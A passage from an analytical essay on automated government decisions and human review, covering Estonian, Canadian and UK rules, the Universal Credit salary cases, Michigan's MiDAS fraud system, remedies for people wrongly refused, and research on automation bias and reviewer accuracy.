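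Canada's directive fits this case better, at least in principle. It applies to permits and to decisions about businesses, and its questionnaire includes damage to an ecosystem. But an authority that made the Estonian Environmental Board's mistake could easily avoid a human decision without meaning to. If it believed it was only applying fixed legal criteria, it might consider the system outside the directive. If it did complete the questionnaire, it would probably give a low score to an effect it had not examined. Of the four rules, only the Estonian one clearly requires a human here, and even it did not help until an association went to court.

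If the woman whose employer mistyped her earnings accepts the letter wrongly refusing her a benefit and does nothing, the refusal is still unlawful under the Estonian rule. But no official will look at her file unless somebody discovers the mistake.

The GDPR would help her if no law authorised the automation, since the prohibition applies without a complaint. Once a law authorises it, she has to act. In the United Kingdom she has to act even without such a law, although the office must inform her about the automated decision. The right to contact an official in the Estonian drafts also helps only those who use it. If an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people and one in ten objects, officials will examine 100 of those refusals and the other 900 will stand. Someone who reads official letters with ease, or has an adviser, is more likely to object than someone who is ill or does not speak the language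 well.

Canada's rule would protect her without a complaint at Level III or IV, but not at Level I or II. A more direct solution would be to require an official to make every refusal and let the system handle full approvals, as Norway does for some immigration applications. This takes staff time in proportion to the number of refusals. For most benefits, that seems a better use of staff time than reviewing refusals only when someone writes to complain, since the letters come from the people most able to write them.

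In a high-stakes example, a law withdraws a driving licence at a fixed number of penalty points, and a lorry driver who reaches that number will lose his job. The automated system has counted his points correctly, and the law allows no exceptions. The Estonian rule does not require a human, because the system meets every legal requirement. He can ask for an official under the GDPR if a law authorises the automation, and he can also ask for one in the United Kingdom, but an honest official can only confirm the result. Canada's directive probably would not cover the system, because the system applies a clear statutory criterion.

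The Canadian and Estonian rules can lead to different results when a decision takes judgment, such as whether someone is too ill to work. Canada requires a human to make the final decision at Level III or IV, even if the system is usually right. The version of the Estonian rule tied to available technology would not require a human decision if the system could lawfully make the assessment.

There is a good argument for the Canadian approach. Nobody knows beforehand which decisions the system will get right, and the same error rate does far more harm when each mistake costs someone €200,000 instead of €200. A second examination can catch a mistake before it does harm, which is especially useful when the mistake would be hard to reverse. However, officials may also overturn correct decisions, just as they may reject correct matches. Severe consequences are therefore a good reason to look for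 a better check, but they do not show that review by an official is a better check.

Authorities in EU countries can combine these approaches, and sometimes they must. The GDPR applies directly in Estonia, so an Estonian office that automates benefit refusals needs both a system that can decide lawfully and a law that authorises the automation with suitable safeguards. When a permit to fell trees on a company's land involves no personal data, only the national rule applies.

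## What happens when a system cannot comply with the law

Step 4 of the argument for a human decision is that an authority must still decide the cases its system cannot handle, and must decide them lawfully. An authority that discovers such a fault has five courses open to it:

- Send the affected cases to officials. This takes staff time in every case, and somebody has to be able to pick the cases out.
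- Repair the system. This can be expensive, and people still need decisions while the work goes on.
- Stop using the system. The authority then also loses the fast, correct decisions, and it may no longer employ the people who used to make them.
- Seek a change in the law, so that the rule becomes one the system can apply. The new rule may be worse for the people whom the old one protected.
- Carry on and defend the results. This costs little until somebody wins in court.

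Only the last course conflicts with step 4, and only if the results really are unlawful. Authorities sometimes argue that the results are lawful because the law must take account of how computers work. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023), a speech by a UK Supreme Court judge, describes one such case. A taxpayer, Mr Tooth, had entered a loss in the free-text space of his tax return instead of the box the tax authority wanted. The authority treated the return as deliberately inaccurate, arguing that a computer would read each box separately and could not use one to interpret another. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a document in English does not change its meaning because a computer reads it.

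An authority therefore can't treat a weakness in its software as a legal rule, but lawmakers can write a rule with the software in mind. Two English cases tested how far they may go.

### Two salaries in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, whether or not they work. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it for monthly "assessment periods", each starting on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Employers report wages to the tax authority, the department receives the figures, and its software works out the award. Parents and people with limited capability for work can earn a set amount, called the work allowance, without losing any benefit. At the time of the case, each pound of wages above that amount reduced the award by 63 pence.

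*Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal case, concerned four single mothers. One of them, Danielle Johnson, worked as a school dinner lady for £472 a month. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last day of the month, or earlier if that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday. When she was paid early, two salaries fell in one assessment period, and she appeared to have earned nothing in the next.

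With one salary in each period and an allowance of £192, the software would deduct

0.63 × (£472 − £192) = £176.40

from each award, or £352.80 over two periods. With both salaries in the first period, it deducted

0.63 × (£944 − £192) = £473.76

and then nothing in the second. Ms Johnson lost about £121 each time, because one of her two allowances had no wages to apply to. For someone with her dates, this happened four times in 2018, which makes about £484 for the year. She told the court she was losing £500. By April 2020 the allowance had risen to £292, and each lost allowance cost £184.

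The awards also varied widely from month to month. Ms Johnson's ranged from about £480 to more than £900, and another claimant, Claire Woods, received £64 in one month and over £1,000 in others. Ms Woods turned down a promotion because receiving two of the higher salaries in one period would have ended her award for that month. The women could not easily avoid the problem because employers would not run a separate payroll for them, and a new claim kept the old dates unless the person had gone without the benefit for more than six months.

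In January 2019 the High Court ruled that officials could adjust the earnings figure when a salary belonged to another month, because the regulations said only that earnings were "to be based on" the amounts received. The Court of Appeal disagreed, "with some reluctance". Many claimants receive bonuses, advances or lump sums for work done in other months, and a general power to adjust would have required officials to decide which period each payment belonged to. The regulations were meant to let a computer do the calculation, so the court read them in a way that allowed it.

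The women still won. The court held that the minister's refusal to make an exception for this one problem was irrational, meaning that no reasonable minister could have struck the balance that way. The refusal harmed many people, had no policy reason behind it, and discouraged work, which the scheme was designed to encourage.

The department had argued that a repair would cost too much. One witness put it at £7.35 million at least, and another at "many hundreds of millions". Correcting one claimant's award by hand would take an official an hour and a half. The fault may have affected 85,000 people, so one correction for each would have taken 127,500 hours, or about 75 officials working full time for a year. The lowest repair estimate comes to £86 per person, less than Ms Johnson lost each time, but the highest would have been hard to justify for this problem alone.

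Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, did not believe the software was so hard to change. The dates of weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, so a program could detect when a claimant's payday fell at the end of the assessment period, look for two roughly equal payments and move one. The department had already amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer", and it had a workaround for people whose apparently missing salary would have made them subject to a limit on benefits.

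Later events support her view. *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay*, by the Child Poverty Action Group, the charity that represented three of the women, reports that amended regulations took effect on 16 November 2020. They let the department move one of two monthly salaries into another period. Officials did this by hand at first, and the software has done it since August 2021. The department made all these changes within 14 months of the judgment. Courts are right to test estimates like that of the department's witness, who had said that an automatic solution would mean rebuilding the calculator from scratch.

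The software double counted because the regulations required it. The regulations were at fault, but their drafters had written them to suit the software. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, traces the double counting to the design of the computer system, which is only part of the explanation.

### Four weeks' pay in a calendar month

Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week as a carer for her grandmother, at the minimum rate of £8.21 an hour. Her employer paid her every four weeks. Britain caps the total benefits a household can receive, in her case at £1,666.67 a month, but lifts the cap in any assessment period in which the claimant receives enough wages. The threshold is what someone would earn in a calendar month from 16 hours a week at the minimum rate:

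£8.21 × 16 × 52 ÷ 12 ≈ £569

Her four-weekly wages were

£8.21 × 16 × 4 ≈ £525

She worked exactly the hours on which the threshold is based, but fell £44 short of it in 11 of the 12 periods. In the twelfth she received two payments. Each time she fell short, the cap reduced her benefit by about £490, roughly 20 percent. Over 11 months she lost about £5,400, more than ten times what Ms Johnson lost in 2018.

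In July 2020, High Court judge Neil Garnham held that the reasoning in *Johnson* applied even more strongly to Ms Pantellerisco. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, called the similarity between the cases "superficial".

| | Johnson | Pantellerisco |
| --- | --- | --- |
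| Pay cycle | Monthly, as the scheme expected | Every four weeks |
| Cause of the loss | A salary paid early because of a weekend or holiday | A pay cycle that did not match the assessment period |
| Approximate loss in a year | £484 | £5,400 |
| People affected | Possibly 85,000 | Unknown, but a substantial number |
| Available repair | Move one salary to the next period | No worked-out proposal |
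| Result | Irrational not to correct it | Lawful |

The matter depended on the scheme's principles and plainly not on the size of the loss. In Johnson, the claimants had the monthly salaries for which the department had designed the scheme, and under the regulations they were clearly meant to have an allowance every month. Moving a salary that had arrived a day early left the scheme's principles intact. Ms Pantellerisco's difficulty came from those principles, which used the calendar month as the unit and wages actually received as the measure. Ministers had chosen both deliberately and both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations, so the court was slow to interfere.

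The cases also differed in how easy the problem would be to fix. Ms Pantellerisco's lawyers suggested counting hours worked, which would have reversed the government's decision to count wages. A narrower solution was to credit her with wages she had earned but not yet received. Garnham had thought this manageable, because employers' returns already show how often they pay each worker. Underhill answered that knowing the pay cycle doesn't settle how to treat wages that have not arrived, particularly for people with several jobs or changing hours.

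That answer is reasonable, but the department had only outlined these difficulties, and the court accepted the outline as enough. Claimants can hardly design a detailed fix for software they cannot inspect. If they lose because nobody has shown a straightforward fix, a department benefits from explaining little about its system. The department said it was considering reforms, and the court hoped it would succeed. By then, Ms Pantellerisco had found a job that paid monthly, for the same hours at the same rate.

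The duty set out by the Estonian Supreme Court would not have helped her much either. A system complies with that duty if its data are right and it applies every legal rule, and this system applied the threshold correctly. An authority can therefore meet the duty by having the law rewritten to fit its software. Protection then depends on how closely courts examine the law itself, and in Pantellerisco the courts left the choice largely to ministers.

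### A portal stricter than the law

In Estonia's weapons-permit case, which the Supreme Court decided on 24 March 2025, the system was stricter than the statute. The police portal refused Mr Tammer's application because it lacked a medical certificate, although section 15 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to accept incomplete applications. He applied two days late, and the police told him he should have booked his medical appointments earlier.

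According to Riigikohus, a portal may guide applicants with compulsory fields and may even refuse incomplete applications, but only if people have another way to submit them that is not unreasonably burdensome and is easy to find information about. Mr Tammer could have sent his application by e-mail and knew it, so the majority did not condemn the portal. But it held that the long waiting times, which he could not have been expected to foresee, excused the delay. The police had to restore the deadline and reconsider his application.

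Pilving reports a dissenting opinion that portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. This is presumably Pilving's own opinion, which the Court's website lists as "additional". That label would fit if Pilving agreed that Mr Tammer should win but wanted a different rule for the portal.

The majority in effect let the police keep a faulty system as long as an official could receive what it rejected. This costs little, and it worked for an applicant who knew about the e-mail route and was willing to sue. But someone who takes the portal's refusal as final won't send the e-mail, and no official will know they tried to apply. The dissent's solution reaches those people too. The majority expected its position to become outdated. It said that portals must meet stricter legal requirements as more people come to rely on them, and that there may soon be no suitable alternative.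 It also thought a portal was probably safer than e-mail for personal data, which makes e-mail an odd long-term alternative for sending a medical certificate.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The American state of Michigan carried on for much longer. Its unemployment agency replaced staff with a $46 million program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to detect benefit fraud. According to *Technology and Public Law*, the opening chapter of a book on automated government, MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and automatically entered a finding against the person.

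A discrepancy shows at most that one of two records is wrong. A claimant and an employer may assign the same wages to different weeks without either lying, and fraud requires an intention to deceive, which neither record shows. Later review put the system's error rate at 93 percent. Between 2013 and 2015, the system falsely accused more than 40,000 people of fraud.

The agency demanded the money back with interest and added a 400 percent penalty. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest, and some people reported fines as high as $100,000. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds. About 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy. Others could not rent a home or find work because of their damaged credit, and two attempted suicide.

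The system paid for itself in the short run, collecting more than $60 million in four years. Stopping it would have been costly and awkward because the agency had laid off people who could have examined the cases.

In a settlement of February 2017, the agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review, to reverse certain fraud findings and to refund the people affected. The refunds did not compensate people for other harm. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a Michigan Supreme Court judgment of July 2022, allowed people to claim damages from state agencies that had breached their constitutional rights. The state settled the class action for $20 million in January 2023, when people accused in 2013 had been waiting about ten years. Shared equally among everyone falsely accused, this would have been less than $500 each, although some of them may not have belonged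 to the class.

The program and the settlement together cost roughly as much as MiDAS had collected, not counting refunds. If the 2022 ruling had existed in 2013, the agency would have had a stronger financial reason to check a sample of its findings before sending the demands.

### What people can obtain

The quickest remedy is for the authority itself to make the correction, without a court, but this requires the person to know what is wrong. Csatlós (2025), in *Automation in Action*, examined closed files at a court in Szeged, Hungary, where the election office automatically rejects applications whose details do not match its register. Some applicants had misspelt a name or given a birthplace differently. Many learned of the mismatch only from the court's decision, after the electoral deadline had passed. A corrected application sent in time would have succeeded.

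Often the court could only confirm that the rejection matched the register. If the mistake came from the criminal records system, the election office had no power to restore the person's right to vote, and its decision did not name the authority that could. Csatlós warns that the sample is too small for general conclusions. But in these files, one sentence naming the mismatch would have spared several people a lawsuit, which shows why a duty to give reasons matters even for simple automated decisions.

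If the authority does not correct the decision, a court can annul it, as the Estonian court did with the felling permits. The authority must then decide again if anything is left to decide. Annulment works less well when a general rule is at fault. Striking down the earnings regulation in Johnson would have left no method for calculating anyone's award. The court therefore issued a declaration, a binding statement that the calculation was irrational and unlawful for people in the claimants' position, and left the minister to find a solution.

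The department later argued that this declaration did not affect decisions made under the old regulations. The Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) concerned a hospital records assistant who had received no Universal Credit for four periods in 2020 because each contained two salary payments. The department accepted that her case matched Ms Johnson's. A lower tribunal had sympathised but dismissed her appeal because the amended regulations were not retroactive.

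Judge Wright allowed the appeal. Ministers must obey a declaration even though it contains no command, and this one applied at least as far back as the decisions that Ms Johnson and the others had challenged. But the judge could not calculate what JN should receive. The old method was unlawful, the new one did not yet apply, and deleting words from the old regulation produced no usable rule. Only the department could decide her case again, and someone had to work out a lawful method because neither the program nor the written rules supplied one. The Upper Tribunal noted that the department had already done this for Ms Johnson for at least some periods, apparently by manually overriding the computer.

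Repayment covers the money the authority took or failed to pay, but not the consequences of going without it. Erin Barrett, another claimant in Johnson, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and borrowed from her parents, her brother and friends. Back payments of benefit would not cover credit-card interest or the cost of being taken to court.

Damages can cover such losses, but they are harder to get. In English law, an unlawful decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, so the claimant needs a further ground, such as negligence or a breach of human rights. The Michigan ruling was valuable because it supplied such a ground, but the people affected had to spend years establishing it.

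An order to stop is the only remedy on this list that protects people who have not yet received a decision. It is also the most disruptive, and judges use it sparingly. In a 2018 case that the Upper Tribunal cites, a British surveillance law partly conflicted with EU law. The High Court refused to suspend the law immediately, because that would have caused chaos, and gave the government about six months to amend it. In Estonia, the Supreme Court refused to halt all felling permits in the green network, to protect forest owners. The Michigan settlement stopped only the decisions made without human review. This suits most faulty systems that impose burdens, because delay hurts the authority more than the people waiting for decisions. For a system that pays benefits, a sudden stop could leave thousands without money, so a court would do better to set a deadline for the repair and require officials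 to correct the known errors until then.

### The decisions nobody challenged

These remedies normally begin with a complaint. After the judgment in Johnson, a minister told parliament that the department knew of about 1,000 affected claimants who had disputed their earnings, according to Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*, a copy of the record. If 85,000 people were affected, that is just over 1%. The minister added that the others were hard to identify, and that many had lost nothing overall because a higher award followed the lower one. This is true of people without a work allowance, whose deductions usually add up to the same amount, but Ms Johnson and other parents with an allowance did lose money.

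The amended regulations apply only to assessment periods that began on or after 16 November 2020. For earlier periods, CPAG advises claimants to request a reconsideration from the department and then appeal, and it offers a template letter. CPAG understands that tribunals have been allowing these appeals. But claimants must first realise that an odd award from several years ago was unlawful.

British law can block even those who do realise it. Under section 27 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, known as the anti-test-case rule, a ruling that the department has misread the law may not help other claimants for periods before the ruling. CPAG's *Erosion* warns that the rule may prevent people from relying on a January 2025 judgment, about a different part of Universal Credit, for earlier months. The rule did not stop JN, because it applies to test cases that arise as appeals, and Ms Johnson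 had brought a judicial review, a direct challenge to the lawfulness of the department's actions. Whether thousands of people can recover their money may therefore depend on whether another claimant's lawyers chose an appeal or a judicial review.

The rule helps governments know what they owe and spares them from reopening years of paper files, which could cost more than the sums at stake. These reasons are much weaker for automated decisions, because the same program made the same mistake in every similar case and the authority has the wages, dates and awards in its own database. Once it has corrected the program, it can often run the old cases again. Lady Justice Rose saw no difficulty in identifying people whose monthly payday coincided with the end of their assessment period. Some old records will be incomplete, and officials would have to examine those, but the authority should still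 correct the clear cases.

Waiting for complaints also rewards the authority for its mistake. Suppose a faulty calculation costs 50,000 people £484 each, or £24.2 million in total. If 1,000 of them complain, the authority repays £484,000 and keeps the rest. It should have to search for the others itself, at least where it took money from them or underpaid them and the records show who they are. The law already permits this in part. The Upper Tribunal points out that the department may revise a past decision at any time if it rested on an official error, but this power does little for people unless the department has to use it.

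Decisions in an applicant's favour are harder to reopen. A forest owner may have sold timber or signed a contract in reliance on an automatic felling permit, and is not to blame for errors in the software that issued it. If the trees are still standing, the authority can examine the plot and weigh that reliance against the damage that felling would do. After the felling, it can at most require replanting or compensate someone who has suffered a loss, and neither will replace the lost nesting sites within the next few decades.

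## What a human review must include, and whether it corrects errors

Most ways of dealing with an automated system that cannot comply with the law end with an official reviewing the case. The fifth step of the argument for a human decision assumes that the official can do what the system could not. Regulators have become fairly specific about what officials need for this, and researchers have tested how people behave when a computer has already given them an answer.

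### What a reviewer needs

The woman who lost her housing supplement because her employer reported earnings of €1,500 instead of €1,300 could still lose it if the software only proposed the refusal and an official had to confirm it. An official who checks 100 files in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for hers. If the official sees that the income on the screen is above the limit and clicks "confirm", a person has taken part in the decision but has examined only what the software had already examined.

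The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, guidance for agencies in New South Wales, Australia, lists what an official may need for human involvement to be genuine. The list includes time to consider the output and the person's circumstances, access to the information the system used, an understanding of how the system works, and the authority and practical ability to reject its output. In the example, extra time would help little unless the official could also see a payslip. An official who had the payslip but did not know how the program calculates income could miss its failure to deduct maintenance. An official who noticed both mistakes would still have to confirm the refusal if only a manager could overrule the program.

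The ICO's *Human review* recommends training, a manageable caseload and reviewers who are independent and can influence senior managers. It also recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides the system, with the reasons. Such a log is useful, but if officials must give reasons only when they disagree with the system, agreeing saves them work. An authority could reduce that incentive by also asking for reasons in a sample of the cases where they agreed.

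Officials may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). Sometimes the supposed overseers have no power to intervene. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group that Ofqual had set up could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

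*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report to the British parliament by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, says the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must also be allowed, and able in practice, to act on that view in the time available.

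Regulators have an easier task when no human took part in the decision. In August 2026, for example, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber said it would appeal, Euronext reports.

### What the official knew about the system

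An official can examine one file carefully and still not know how often the system makes errors. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that English law already addresses this problem. The special safeguards in article 22C do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, but authorities still have a common-law duty to inquire, named after *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976).

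Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The minister doubted that the council could select the pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked the right question, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew what the teachers had threatened, but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

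Huq argues that an official whose decision depends materially on AI must inquire into the system as well as the case. The official needs some basis for believing that the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is enough depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. In the housing case, the official would want to know which registers the program reads, how old the figures are, which deductions it makes and how often its earlier refusals were wrong. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly applies the duty to data. An authority that cannot explain where its key inputs came from, or how good they are, may struggle to defend its decision.

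The duty to inquire is not very strict. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. Paul Craig, author of a leading administrative law textbook, questions whether this test is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more its decision depends on knowing whether the recommendation is reliable.

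Huq's argument is strong against officials who know nothing about a system they depend on. It is less useful to someone who received a wrong decision, because an official may reasonably rely on a program that is right in 98 percent of cases.

Lord Diplock's first question would have been more useful at Päraküla. The Environmental Board apparently looked only for a specific ban on felling, and information about the software's reliability would not have corrected that mistake.

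### How people respond to a computer's answer

For years, lawmakers required human review without much evidence that it worked. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents, 20 of which restricted "solely" automated decisions. The 41 documents rarely cited evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, and Green concluded from the research available at the time that people cannot reliably catch them. Green also argued that review can do harm, because human supervision makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame the supervisor when something goes wrong.

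A common explanation for poor review is automation bias, which means relying on the computer's answer instead of looking for information oneself. Researchers first identified it in cockpit crews, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*.

The strength of automation bias depends a good deal on who takes part in the experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of those nine gave paid online workers tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing something close to their real job showed much weaker bias or none. But in an experiment described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and experienced and inexperienced doctors alike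 became significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment on whether professionals would correct a discriminatory program. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their payment depended on how a chosen applicant performed. One group of 460 decided without help. A second group of 474 saw recommendations from a program that ignored gender and nationality. A third group of 477 saw recommendations from a program that used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

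The warning made very little difference. Participants followed the biased program as often as the fair one, in 55 percent of cases according to Gaudeul and colleagues. This is far from blind obedience, since choosing between two applicants at random would match a recommendation about half the time. But their oversight did not prevent the biased program's discrimination. The fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. The participants were private-sector staff making choices for a few euros, so the percentages may not apply to a benefits office. Still, an authority that discovers a bias in its system should fix the system, because warning its officials may achieve very little.

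The participants also tended to accept recommendations that matched what they already preferred. *Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen) found similar behaviour among police officers, who followed an AI system's recommendations when these confirmed their own judgment. Such officers can reject a bad recommendation that conflicts with their experience, but they may also reject a good one, and they will not notice a mistake they share with the system. But 1,345 Dutch civil servants, tested shortly after a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, did not follow advice more readily when it matched stereotypes, probably because the scandal had made them more cautious.

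Officials can also largely ignore a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of American caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and left out context. The transcripts alone cannot establish whether these reasons were good or merely convenient, because they do not show what later happened to the child.

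### When officials know something the system does not

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment in Colorado that did follow the children. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The experiment covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. A random draw determined for each household whether the team could see the score.

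Among children whose scores the teams could see, hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change that is only just significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.046). The teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available, but they did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores.

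These results show that the software helped the officials. Testing whether the officials also improved on the software would have required letting the program decide alone for some families, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what such decisions would have achieved, and found that workers with the tool would probably have done better than the program alone. Their plausible explanation is that the workers knew the new allegation, understood what went into the score and discussed each case together. An official who works alone, clicking through refusals with only the program's data on the screen, has none of these advantages.

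Older evidence also shows people catching a program's errors. Chouldechova (2022) examined a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault made the risk tool show some wrong scores. The call workers followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, presumably because they could compare the score with what the caller had said.

But extra information improves decisions only when reviewers use it well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a comparison of 62 judges who decided whom to release before trial. Some did better than an algorithm's recommendations, and they were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this predicted little about their conduct. The sample is small, but it suggests that an authority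 needs to find out which reviewers improve decisions and what they look at.

### Reviewing every case or only the doubtful ones

Even good reviewers sometimes change a correct decision, so the number of correct decisions they see matters. The figures in the following example are invented. A system makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong. If officials review every case, catch 30 percent of the errors and spoil 1 percent of the correct decisions, they mend

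0.30 × 2,000 = 600

decisions and spoil

0.01 × 98,000 = 980.

The review leaves 380 more wrong decisions than before. Now suppose the officials see only 5,000 cases that the system or a colleague has flagged as doubtful, and that these include 1,500 of the errors. With more time for each case, they fix 70 percent of those errors but still change 1 percent of the correct decisions to wrong ones. They fix 1,050 errors and introduce 35 new ones.

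| Review | Errors the reviewers see | Mended | Spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Every case, 30% of errors caught | 2,000 | 600 | 980 | 2,380 |
| Flagged cases, 30% of errors caught | 1,500 | 450 | 35 | 1,585 |
| Flagged cases, 70% of errors caught | 1,500 | 1,050 | 35 | 985 |

The row with flagged cases and the weaker reviewers shows two effects separately. Showing the same reviewers fewer correct decisions reduces the number of wrong ones from 2,380 to 1,585, and better reviewing removes another 600. The higher catch rate is realistic if the authority keeps its staff. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing every case takes 25,000 hours. The same hours would allow five for each flagged case, enough for an official to telephone an employer, read the case law or visit a forest.

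The benefit of review depends on how well the flags identify errors. If they were no better than chance, the 5,000 flagged cases would contain only 100 errors, and the careful reviewers would correct 70 wrong decisions but make 49 right ones wrong. The EDPS warns that a system may have no mechanism for referring unusual cases to a human, even when it detects uncertainty. It recommends, for example, that a welfare system alert an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. That alert would catch the mistyped wages if the form asked claimants what they earned.

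Learning systems can flag their least certain predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty is often greatest for groups that are under-represented in the data. Flagging would therefore make members of those groups wait longer and depend more on the individual official. The paper compares withholding an uncertain prediction from the official with showing it alongside a yellow warning. Sargeant and colleagues consider the warning safer under British equality law, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. Withholding the prediction has the clear advantage that officials cannot defer to it.

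An authority can measure how often its officials correct wrong decisions and how often they change correct ones to wrong ones. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which the authority gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree with the system. If an office planted 100 wrong decisions among the ordinary files and officials caught 30, it would have a rough estimate of their catch rate. The office would have to remove the planted files before anyone received a letter. To learn how many correct decisions officials make wrong, it would need a second, independent examination of some of their changes.

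### Wrong entries, missing rules and questions of judgment

Reviewers catch some errors much more often than others, and a single catch rate doesn't show this. A reviewer who reads the same register as the program sees the same wrong €1,500, whether the review takes four minutes or five hours. As under the American rule on computer matching, the official needs another source, such as a payslip or the woman herself. The hotline workers are therefore a better model than an official who compares the output with the data that produced it.

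If the program lacks the rule on maintenance, the file may still contain all the necessary facts, and an official who knows the housing law can supply the rule. Review works best in this case, as long as the official checks the calculation against the statute, but officials may think that check unnecessary. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that supports Dutch caseworkers who decide on municipal benefits. The paper identifies a risk that caseworkers rely on Avola too much because it seems simply to implement the law, and so looks free of the faults people expect in data-driven software.

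An official who applies a rule missing from the program should also report that it is missing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the program wrongly refuses 400 people a supplement because it does not deduct maintenance. Reviewers who catch 30 percent of these errors help 120 people and leave 280 without the supplement. If one of those reviewers gets the program corrected and the office reruns the old cases, all 400 receive the supplement. The NSW Ombudsman's list therefore includes the ability to change the system or request a change. These measures do not help when the authority itself misreads the law, as the Environmental Board apparently did.

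Questions of judgment are different because nobody can look up the right answer. If a woman pays her tax 40 days late because she was in hospital, the tax office may choose whether to waive the interest. It makes little sense to count an official's decision in her case as correcting an error or introducing one without first agreeing on what fairness requires. Discrimination poses a similar problem. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), EU law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistical measures to decide what counts as discriminatory, so it is hard to show that a program unduly influenced a reviewer.

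For such questions, the official should make the decision rather than check the program's answer. The official can find out about the hospital stay, hear the woman, consider what the interest is for and give reasons that a court can examine. An inexpensive precaution is to hide the program's recommendation until the official has recorded a provisional view. This would show whether the official had a view before seeing the recommendation, though it would not ensure that the view was a good one.

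### When the system errs less than officials

There is a serious case against requiring officials to make the decisions. Green, although critical of government algorithms, cites research suggesting that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Suppose officials deciding alone would get 4,000 of the 100,000 cases wrong and the system gets 2,000 wrong. Returning all the cases to officials would produce 2,000 more wrong decisions, and it would be little comfort to the people affected that a human had made them. If reviewing every case also adds errors, as it did in the earlier example, the authority might do best to let the system decide alone.

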